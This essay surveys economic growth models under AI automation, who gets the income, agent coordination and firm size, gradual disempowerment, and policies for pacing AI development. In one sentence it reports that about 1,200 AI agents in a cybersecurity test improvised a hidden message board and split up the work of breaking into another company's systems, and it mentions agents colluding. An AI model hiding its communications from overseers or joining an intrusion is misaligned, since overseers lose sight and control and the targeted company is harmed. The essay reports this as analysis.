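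Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. In their model, machines take over more tasks every year, but essential tasks that are hard to improve limit growth, so it can stay steady while automation continues. They also found conditions under which AI that automates research would make output infinite on a definite date, as in Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge.

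Later work on these "weak links" has produced some very low forecasts. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. Potlogea and Ho's own model, which Epoch AI built to bring economists and AI researchers closer together, produces surges in growth more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

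Physical work is an obvious candidate for the tenth task. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compare the economy to a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely clever. The player would still miss balls that are out of reach or too fast. They think AI may take over purely informational work, but that most production also requires physical action. Their argument gets weaker as robots get better, since capable robots can also do physical work such as roofing.

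*Eureka all day long* cites a review of the published models, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), for the finding that fully automating production would not by itself cause a growth explosion, in which growth keeps accelerating. Suppose $100 of machines produces $50 of goods a year without any workers. If the owners reinvest $20 of that and $10 of machinery wears out, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year. This is very fast by historical standards, but growth stays at 10% unless the machines improve. An explosion therefore requires AI to speed up research as well as production.

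### Who gets the income

If competition sets each worker's pay in the ten-task economy equal to what their work adds to output, each begins with a tenth of an output of 1. Once AI has made nine tasks free, the tenth worker receives the entire output of 10, a hundred times their earlier pay, and the other nine earn nothing. If those nine can all move to the tenth task, the ten workers share an output of 100, and each earns a hundred times as much as at the start.

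The owners of the AI earn surprisingly little. If AI makes the nine tasks a thousand times as productive instead of free, those tasks together account for less than 1% of all income. Things that are cheap and plentiful, such as tap water, bring in little income however useful they are.

All this reverses when AI learns the tenth task. The cost of running AI then limits pay, as in Hanson's em economy, so wages that had risen a hundredfold could fall to almost nothing. The economist William Nordhaus and others showed that if machines replace people easily enough and owners keep accumulating them, all income eventually goes to the owners, according to a magazine article quoted by Outside the Beltway. Capital's share of income can therefore approach zero or 100%, depending on whether AI can do the last tenth of the work.

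Perhaps some tasks will always need people because customers want a person. In Patel's podcast interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the economist Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, suggested that the "relational sector" would stay scarce. This sector consists of goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement, such as a ballet. Patel doubted that people doing things for one another could ever be a large part of an economy in which machines build the factories and do the research.

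Both could be right. In the ten-task economy, the scarce task takes nearly all the income because nothing can be produced without it. But most people could do without ballet, and a machine economy could build factories without it. Human services could support high wages across a whole population only if people with money wanted a lot of them and refused cheaper substitutes.

### A century of technology in a decade

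In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that can replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. They work out their case in detail for a pace of at least a century of progress in a decade, or ten times the pace since 1925.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year, growing by 4% annually, and AI does one unit, growing tenfold annually. Total effort rises by 13% in the first year and 83% in the second, and more than quintuples in the third. Over those three years, AI's share of the work rises from about 1% to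 about 90%.

More effort may not bring proportionally more progress, because easy discoveries come first. But if AI effort grows tenfold a year, diminishing returns delay the acceleration only briefly. If doubling the pace of progress takes four times the effort, a tenfold pace takes a hundred times the effort instead of ten times, which AI effort would reach in two years instead of one.

Slow experiments, which More raised as an objection to Vinge, are a more serious obstacle. If they take up a tenth of research time and cannot be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times faster, just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If they take up a fifth, research could be at most five times faster, and a century of progress would take 20 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect uneven progress, with larger gains in mathematics than in drug development.

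Events since then fit the part of the forecast about unevenness. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* observed in July 2026 that AI had started to take over mathematicians' work before truck drivers'. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, while there were slightly more long-distance truck drivers than a decade earlier.

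Faster technology would also put pressure on institutions that can't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. They also imagine technology developing at its actual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments would make the same number of decisions with much less thought. This conditional forecast about the quality of decisions depends more on how fast people can think and act, which we know a good deal about, than on what any AI would want.

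A century of technological progress isn't the same as a century of economic growth. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century. The same rise in ten years would require growth of about 22% a year. In the ten-task economy where workers can't switch tasks, AI would have to make about 86% of all tasks free within the decade to achieve this.

### Beyond human level

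*From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026 by Tim Genewein and thirteen colleagues at Google DeepMind, multiplies three yearly trends to estimate how quickly the supply of AI might grow. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as a year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is roughly 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate, the effective supply of computing would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

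Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever, so Genewein and colleagues also work out what happens if it stops growing. Better hardware and methods alone would cut the cost of a given job by about three-quarters each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call this "cognitive industrialization", because the thinking that today's AI can do would become a standard commodity, as cloth did when factories began to make it. This could happen even if the best AI systems stopped improving. But demand may also grow, for example because a company defending its network can't rely on last year's cheap model if attackers use this year's best one.

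Genewein's essay *What comes after AGI?* (19 November 2026) presents the same material for general readers. A Russian summary, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), gives a more cautious estimate that allows for physical and economic limits. By that estimate, the number of available agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could still grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within a decade. Genewein thinks more and faster agents might be enough to reach some forms of superintelligence, which he defines as reliably outperforming large teams of specialists on work that takes them years.

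He describes four routes from AGI to that point, which could all operate at once. Developers could keep making models larger and training them on more data, but good data is running short and larger models bring smaller gains. They could find new methods that fix present weaknesses, such as AI's difficulty in continuing to learn after training. They could get millions of agents to work together, though the agents might spread errors or collude. Or AI could improve its own software, training and chips. According to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a Romanian summary, self-improvement can stall if nobody can reliably tell whether a change is an improvement.

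One possible obstacle to AI progress is the difficulty of forming new concepts. A Japanese summary of the June paper, 一色 (2026), *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, attributes this point to Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors. Lerchner doubts that a model trained only on what people knew before Newton could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack the necessary concepts. If AI has to test new concepts in the world before it can use them, its progress will depend on the speed of experiments rather than the supply of computing.

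According to the same summary, the DeepMind team thinks AI is unlikely to stop exactly at human level, because that would require several obstacles to all be insurmountable. Even if individual models stopped improving, large numbers of them might outperform people. The team's best guess, held with low confidence, is that AI will either stall before AGI or progress fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence, though they can't rule out an intelligence explosion. They expect a series of large changes to society instead of one big step, which would make it harder to say where a singularity begins.

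*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that forecasts of this kind quickly become very uncertain. After a decade, the supply of computing will be about ten million times as large if it grows fivefold a year, and about ten trillion times as large if it grows 20-fold a year. These forecasts differ by a factor of a million, but if AI is confined to nine tasks out of ten, output rises almost exactly tenfold in both cases. Someone who knows which tasks AI can't do might therefore forecast output well, even if they know very little about how capable AI will be.

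### When AI agents learn to cooperate

The ten-task economy leaves out the firms that real workers belong to. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) adds them, using a model that distinguishes competence, or how well an agent does particular tasks, from coordination, or how well agents work with one another.

They illustrate competence with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers who score the reverse. Competence is the same harmonic mean of the two scores as before, so a coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would be more than twice as competent as any of these people, but less competent than the team. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers tested 100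 people in six fields and found that pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

That AI would still cut the team's pay. Suppose each copy costs 1 unit of computing to run, as Imas and colleagues assume, and copies cooperate as well as people do. AI firms could enter the market freely, so competition would push prices down until they just covered the firms' costs. A human team member, who produces 1.25 times as much as a copy, could then earn 1.25, compared with 4.13 without AI in the example. Pay falls by about 70%, but nobody has to lose a job, because working still pays more than the 0.25 people get when out of work. This helps explain why Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment.

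Coordination determines how large firms become. Bigger firms can divide up work more finely, but their members spend more effort keeping track of one another. In the example, the most productive size for a firm is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where m is the number of workers and c measures how well they coordinate. Ordinary workers have a c of 0.75, so the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. When c reaches 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and firms grow until they run out of customers.

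Imas and colleagues call this a phase transition, like water freezing. The change looks very sudden in the formula for firm size, but much less so in output per worker. By my calculation, raising c from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best firm 29 times as large but only about doubles what each member produces. Productivity doesn't jump when c passes 1 either. A small further improvement in AI could therefore transform who employs whom while barely affecting that year's growth figures.

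The model leads to four cases. "Minimal AGI" is at least as good as the average person but no better than the best, and well-chosen human teams can still compete with it. "Supercompetent" AI beats everyone at individual tasks but still coordinates imperfectly, so firms need fewer workers and get smaller. "Supercooperative" AI passes the coordination threshold without being the best at every task. According to Infobae, huge firms made up entirely of AI would then suddenly displace smaller ones in large standardized markets such as software and logistics. In one example, people who only coordinate lose their jobs, while specialists who are still better than the machines keep theirs. Superintelligence is both supercompetent and supercooperative.

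Imas and colleagues stress that these cases follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody knows how close AI is to the threshold. They cite 2025 tests in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, but AI has improved a lot since then. In September 2026, after OpenAI used 10,000 agents on an open mathematical problem, its researcher Noam Brown said the number of agents deserved less than 10% of the credit, Infobae reports. But that July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test improvised a hidden message board, and some 700 of them divided up the work of breaking into another company's systems.

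### Growth over the next fifteen years

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet agreed in August 2026. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie (a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*) and one other person staked a combined $60,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. If the winners collect the losers' stakes, the first side makes money on average when the chance of such a year is above 20%.

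A few weeks later, Moll and Imas (2026) answered "Probably not" to the question in their essay's title, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They were responding to people in the AI industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could raise growth to 10% or 15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had advised people to expect the economy to double during the 2030s, possibly more than once.

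Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they expect it to affect economic growth only after long and variable delays. They consider growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable guess, about twice the usual rate in rich countries.

The two camps are closer than their growth rates make them seem. Growth of 4.5% a year for 15 years roughly doubles output, and growth of 10% roughly quadruples it. If all of that growth came from automation in the ten-task economy, with workers fixed in place, AI would have to make about half of all tasks free in the first case and about three-quarters in the second. Even if everyone accepts the model, a forecaster who can't tell whether the share will be half or three-quarters can't tell which camp is right.

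*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), an economist's reply to the discussion, reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on the singularity. Over 40 years, the number of transistors on a chip had grown from fewer than a thousand to hundreds of millions. Meanwhile, the average American was spending more time in the car to get to work and the shops than a generation earlier, and in many cases traveling more slowly. Quiggin thought people who worked with computers all day had mistaken progress in their own field for progress in general. His example shows that a bottleneck can persist despite enormous improvement elsewhere, but not that this one will persist when AI designs and drives the cars.

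### States and firms that no longer need people

Growth models usually assume that governments will keep enforcing contracts and protecting their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues ask why governments do this, and whether they would continue if AI did nearly all the work.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and firms need workers and customers. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by striking, emigrating or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting. As AI takes over these roles, that pressure weakens. Competition makes the replacement of people hard to stop, because a firm or state that keeps people in jobs AI does better will fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce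 one another. For example, firms that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favor AI. People could lose control of their societies in this way without any AI trying to seize power.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If automated firms came to pay 95% of its taxes, the same strike would cost it at most 5% of its tax revenue, so the government could wait it out.

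The ten-task economy suggests that this loss of power might come late. If AI does nine tasks and people do the tenth, output falls to zero if those people stop working, so they have more power than workers have ever had. They lose it when AI learns their task. A forecaster who extrapolated from their growing power would fail to predict that loss.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that governments already look after many people who produce little. Pensioners do well in most democracies because they vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, which could have made its government less dependent on citizens' goodwill, but it is still a democracy. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and many oil states that lacked them are dictatorships. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that pensioners depend on laws that working people help to uphold,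 and that even Norway's government needs Norwegians to run the country. No state has ever been able to do without people, so there is no direct evidence either way.

Patell finds that citizens can keep their welfare when only two states compete, which suggests that the number of competitors may matter as much as the technology. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the danger that AGI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho treats this outcome as an unlikely extreme and thinks great abundance and freedom are also possible. Supercooperative AI would make the dangerous outcome more likely, since a few giant firms are easier to capture than thousands of small ones.

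### Which model applies

Imas has raised a more basic doubt about all such work, which is that economists are unsure which model applies as well as which numbers to put into it. Uncertainty about the model is harder to deal with. Someone unsure about the elasticity of substitution can try every value from 0.2 to 2 and report the range of results. But if one model predicts that all income goes to workers and another that it all goes to owners, averaging them gives an even split that neither predicts.

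Imas proposes starting from an outcome and working backward to the conditions it would require. His essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* considers the fear that an automated economy might shrink because workers who earn no wages can't buy anything. It describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and gather coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. If the owners replace the workers with machines, they receive the income the workers used to spend. The island's output could fall only if the owners neither consumed nor invested that income. This could happen for a while if they expected poor sales and hoarded their money, but it is hard to see why it would last.

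The same method makes MacAskill's bet easier to think about. For automation to raise output by 15% in one year in the ten-task economy, with workers staying where they are, the share of tasks that still need people would have to fall by 13% that year, for example from 50% to about 43%. People can then ask whether companies could retrain staff, get permits and install machines that fast, without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

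A few conclusions hold in all of these economic models. Anything production requires that AI can't supply will limit output. In a competitive market, people can't earn much more than it costs to have AI do the same work equally well. AI capabilities can also improve enormously with little immediate effect on the economy, because AI still can't do some tasks in one model and because coordination is poor in another. Noahpinion's observation that daily life had hardly changed by July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do the remaining tasks.

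Other conclusions reverse when a single assumption changes.

| Conclusion | Assumption behind it | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output reaches a ceiling | Some essential task still needs people | Output grows as fast as people can build machines |
| Growth settles at a steady rate | Machines make goods but don't improve technology | Growth can keep accelerating |
| Wages rise | Displaced workers can move to tasks AI can't do | Most people's wages fall, even if total output rises |
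| Workers receive most of the income | AI can't do the last tasks | Owners of machines receive nearly all of it |
| Firms stay small | AI agents get in each other's way as their numbers grow | A few giant firms take over large markets |
| Governments keep serving citizens | Governments need people, or institutions hold without that need | Citizens depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI |

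Observers can check some of these assumptions before AI reaches human level in everything. They can measure how much performance improves when developers add agents to a team, a measure Imas wants economists to follow more closely. They can also track employment and pay. Infobae cites studies from the DeepMind report in which employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 7.7% to 19% and starting pay fell by 4.2%, while experienced workers kept their jobs and pay. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI could already do a beginner's tasks but not yet a manager's, though the studies don't prove that AI was the cause.

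## Whether to prepare, wait, or avoid crossing a threshold

A government that sees starting pay falling in the jobs most exposed to AI can begin planning for what may come next. Such planning makes sense only if present events are evidence about the future. Anyone who fully accepts the unpredictability claim has to deny this, at least for the world after superhuman intelligence arrives. In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom concluded that if nobody can know anything useful about that world, people can't anticipate how their choices would affect it, so they have no reason to try to make it a good one.

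### What follows from total ignorance

Suppose a government is choosing between paying for safety research, banning the largest AI systems and doing nothing. If it knows nothing about the world after superhuman AI, it has to give a good outcome the same probability under all three options, so that probability can't help it choose between them.

The same argument counts against trying to avoid superhuman AI, as some people want to do, because nobody can foresee its effects. Even if they could describe the world without superhuman AI in perfect detail, they couldn't say whether it was better than a world about which, by their own account, they know nothing.

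Someone who claims to know nothing about the world after transformative AI can judge whether to allow it only by its effects beforehand, so in practice they favor whatever is profitable in the short run. If AI is profitable for the next five years and a ban would be expensive, for example, they would conclude that the government should let companies build it.

When we are ignorant, a cautious person might favor the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but this requires at least a list of possible outcomes for each option. Superhuman AI might kill everyone, which is a reason to avoid it, but extinction may also be a possible outcome of avoiding it. In 1998, Brin worried that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity was doomed without a rapid growth in wisdom.

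Even in 1993, Vinge thought people could influence the singularity. Vinge wrote that small things trigger the largest avalanches and that we have the "freedom to establish initial conditions", though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. To choose a nudge, people need to forecast roughly which outcomes would be dangerous, but they don't need to predict the world afterward in detail.

### Waiting and adapting

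Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about the social effects of nanotechnology in 2001, thought people could prepare for the future without predicting it accurately. They said preparation requires a foundation of knowledge, the ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time. A hospital in Tokyo, for example, can store blood and bolt down its equipment without knowing when the next earthquake will come.

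Bostrom replied that everything on this list depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and watching the present is useful only if it indicates what will happen next. People also need to predict which institutions will be resilient. Strictly speaking, even lifting a glass depends on predicting that the drink will quench your thirst.

Bostrom is right that preparing requires some prediction, but Crow and Sarewitz argued only that the prediction need not be accurate. A hospital in Tokyo, for example, needs to know that the city has earthquakes and that they knock things over. Bostrom also accepted that flexible plans are often a good idea, and that reacting quickly sometimes makes more sense than following a detailed plan.

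Reacting to problems as they arise works if they develop slowly enough for institutions to respond and if people survive their first mistakes. If a regulator takes 18 months to write a rule while the number of AI agents grows tenfold each year, there will be about 32 times as many agents when the rule takes effect as when the regulator started. Nobody can learn from human extinction. Bostrom thought we might be heading toward traps that we could avoid only through foresight.

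### Leaving problems to better advisers

Deferral, or leaving a decision until more capable AI can help with it, is a more ambitious way to wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if developers fail at alignment, and can use superintelligence to solve all its other problems if they succeed. Someone who believes this has little reason to work out today what rights digital minds should have, or who should own resources in space.

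MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree because some challenges will arise before such help exists and some opportunities will close before then. For example, AI might help someone design a biological weapon before it can help anyone defend against one. Aligned AI also wouldn't stop its owners from using it to seize power, and they wouldn't want to ask it how to prevent that.

The choice between working on a problem now and deferring it depends on how likely the help is to arrive too late. Suppose solving a problem today costs 10 units of effort, solving it later with a superintelligent adviser costs 1, and failing to solve it in time costs 100. If there is a 5% chance that the adviser arrives too late, the average cost of deferral is about 6, so it is better to wait. If the chance is 20%, the average cost is about 21, so it is better to start now. The two options are equal at about 9%. (These numbers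 are invented, and they assume that people can solve the problem today if they try.)

People can make this choice without predicting what the superintelligence would advise, but they need to predict whether the problem or the superintelligence will arrive first, and whether the people in charge will listen to its advice.

Animal advocates debated a practical case in 2026. Some were planning for a world in which AI speeds up the development of cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) but the movement still needs skilled campaigners and policy experts. One of them argued that agricultural lobbying is the main cause of bans on cultivated meat, and that it isn't obvious how AGI would change this.

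Another advocate objected that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows because it reaches a natural limit or people choose to stop. In the other, superintelligence makes the world so strange that neither factory farming nor the politics of 2026 survives in anything like its present form. An AGI that can do whatever people do would be a better campaigner and food scientist than any human.

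The objector thought it nearly impossible to say which strategies advocates should follow after AGI, for the same reason that we can't predict a chess champion's moves. But the objector confidently predicted that AGI would shape the future, whether or not people stayed in charge, and that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out all life on Earth. This left several questions to work on before AGI, such as whether aligned AI would be good for animals and how to make it more likely to care about them. The objector also tentatively favored campaigning for a pause in AI development.

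Someone else replied that advocates probably do underrate how strange the future could be, but doubted that this should change much about how they spend their money. The same person was fairly pessimistic that research on such a strange world would yield usable advice. The objector agreed that if AI is too unpredictable, traditional advocacy that does good in the near term has some merit.

For example, suppose a reform frees a million hens from cages in 2028, and superintelligence transforms the world in 2035. The hens will have had seven better years whatever happens next, but money spent on training campaigners for 2040 will probably have been wasted. Raising the chance that superintelligence cares about animals from 90% to 91% might do more good than either, as the objector suggested, but advocates would need to know which actions raise it. Advocates who think the later world is unknowable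 should therefore choose the cage reform.

The weakest part of the objector's argument is the claim that there is no middle ground. In the ten-task economy, AI transforms output while people still do one essential task, and this period could last for years. Farmers and their lobbyists might keep their influence throughout it. The objector thinks the period will probably be short, but economists such as Moll and Imas would dispute that forecast.

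### Scenarios and the choices they hide

*AI 2027* tried to prepare people by describing in detail what might happen. Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) took it as a plausible warning about a future in which AI advances too fast for laws and institutions to keep up. Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, thought the scenario would make readers believe this future was basically inevitable.

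Huang explained this objection in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica. The AI Futures Project emphasized its forecasting credentials and told a smooth story, so readers couldn't easily tell which claims were based on research or where anyone could have acted differently. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety found the story depressing. Huang would have preferred a list of the main causes of AI progress and ways people could influence each one.

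The story's two endings depend on whether an oversight committee votes to slow down. Huang found it bleak that one or two committee members' votes should decide between extinction and a flourishing future. She also thought the story neglected coordination between countries, and that employers wouldn't replace their staff all at once just because research showed that AI could do the work.

Huang reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that his team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. Kokotajlo said that the team would publish recommendations later, and that these would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence and should have published the forecast and the recommendations together.

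A forecast may turn out wrong because people acted on it. Suppose forecasters give an 80% chance of a dangerous race between two countries, and the warning persuades both governments to sign a treaty. The race doesn't happen, and the forecasters seem to have been wrong. They could avoid this by making two conditional forecasts, perhaps 80% without a treaty and 20% with one. Climate scientists do something similar when they estimate future warming for several levels of emissions. Huang's list of ways to influence AI would also consist of conditional forecasts, so she is asking for a more useful kind of prediction, even though she says that people construct the future rather than predict it.

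The AI Futures Project published its recommendations more than a year later. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor's *View* describes the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China together pause the most advanced AI research for a couple of years, with measures to catch cheating. Semafor's writer thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics and greed. But the plan answers part of Huang's complaint, since the story now centers on coordination.

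Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that by November Kokotajlo once again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, but noted that many premises behind such forecasts are hotly contested. Given the disagreement about dates, the blogger Zvi argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it would take too long should superintelligence come in 2027, or if it would fail should superintelligence come later. For example, a company that spent all its money on emergency safety work in 2027 would have nothing left if the dangerous systems came in 2031.

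### Can anyone avoid the threshold?

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen, even if every government was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules built into the machines, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

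Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. Companies and states that believe this will do almost anything to get AGI first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Governments and companies have some room to choose if they recognize how hard it is to be confident about such a forecast.

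Whether belief matters this much depends on what competitors want. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back, and each values both holding back at 10 and both racing at 4. A company that races alone gets 8, because it wins the market but takes more risk than it would like, and a company that holds back alone gets 0. If a company thinks its rival has a 30% chance of racing, holding back is worth 7 on average and racing 6.8, so it should hold back. At 40%, holding back is worth 6 and racing 6.4, so it should race. In this case, Fisher and Severini are right that expecting a race can cause one.

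But if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, a company does better by racing no matter what its rival does, which is the situation Vinge described. Reassuring the company about its rival won't stop it from racing, and only an outside authority or a change in the rewards will.

Events in 2026 fit the first case better for companies than for governments. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. But President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* adds that Trump said the risks Amodei had described "won't happen". A company gives up little by expressing support while its competitors are still racing, so the executives' statements are weak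 evidence of what they would do.

Countries can agree to give up a dangerous technology, but they have reason to worry that others will cheat. Most countries joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing.

The futurist David Wood treats unpredictability as a reason for caution. The Transpolitica chapter on the singularity defines the word to include outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". Wood nevertheless concludes that we have no time to lose, because once superintelligence exists, it will probably be too late to act. He compares the situation to a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, where we can predict that the explosion will be devastating but not when it will happen.

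The bomb analogy works because only the timing is unknown. If we also had no idea what the device was, we would have no reason to evacuate the city. Wood is relying on a prediction that a mind with its own aims and much more power than ours could easily do us great harm. We can make that prediction without being able to say what the mind will do, but it contradicts the claim that we can know nothing useful.

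Wood also recommends tripwires and "canary signals", early signs that an AI system is about to become much more capable. Developers would check each change to a system before making it and monitor the system afterwards. He admits that experts disagree about which signals are meaningful. A warning sign is a conditional forecast, and it helps only if people can identify it in advance and have time to respond.

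### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation can compare crossing a threshold now with delaying. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100, an irreversible loss is worth 0, and crossing now carries a 10% risk of that loss. Crossing now is then worth 90 on average. Suppose a delay reduces the value of either outcome by 3 but gives people time to halve the risk to 5%. Delaying is then worth 95 − 3, or 92, on average, which is better than crossing now.

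In general, delay is worthwhile when

L × (r₀ − r₁) > c

where L is the difference in value between the good outcome and the loss, r₀ is the risk of crossing now, r₁ is the risk after a delay, and c is the cost of the delay. In the example, the delay has to lower the risk by more than three percentage points. A second delay with the same cost would lower it only from 5% to 2.5%, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. The calculation recommends postponing the threshold once and then crossing it.

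Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Value of crossing now | Value of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Delay halves a 10% risk | 90 | 92 |
| The risk is only 5% to begin with, and delay halves it | 95 | 94.5 |
| Delay lowers the risk from 10% to only 8% | 90 | 89 |
| Delay raises the risk from 10% to 12% | 90 | 85 |
| Delay halves a 10% risk, but the loss is worth −100 | 80 | 87 |
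| Delay halves a 10% risk, but there is a 30% chance that a careless rival crosses first, with a 15% risk | 90 | 89 |

A pause could raise the risk if chips and ideas piled up during it and companies used them all at once when it ended. Opponents of a pause also fear that a government strong enough to enforce one would itself become a danger. Supporters reply that countries already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centers are no harder to control.

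Delaying AI means that some people die of diseases it could have helped to cure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure.

To use the calculation, people have to forecast the size of the risk, how much a delay would lower it, what they would lose by waiting, and whether rivals would respect the delay. They also need to know that some losses can't be undone. They don't have to forecast how a superintelligence would think or what people would do all day if things went well. Someone who accepts the unpredictability claim can't estimate the risk of crossing now or later, and can only consider what would be lost by waiting, which is a reason to cross now.

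People can also give something up to keep the option of delay open. Suppose the 10% is an average of two equally likely cases, a dangerous one in which crossing now carries a 20% risk and a safe one with no risk. If delay halves the risk, it raises the value from 80 to 87 in the dangerous case but lowers it from 100 to 97 in the safe one. People who could tell the cases apart in time would delay only in the dangerous one and get 93.5 on average, compared with 92 for always delaying and 90 for never delaying. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 1.5 for reliable warning signs.

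More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, two analysts at the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the United States should prepare for this now by taking steps that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that if nobody does this work in advance, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

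### Slowing down by weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He considers a pause neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to steer the technology, and he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies.

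Anthropic had already put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers this a substantial delay, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* adds that the delay freed staff for security work and helped them fix more than 18,000 problems. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days.

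The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, because other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The waiting periods matter more because they apply to every new model.

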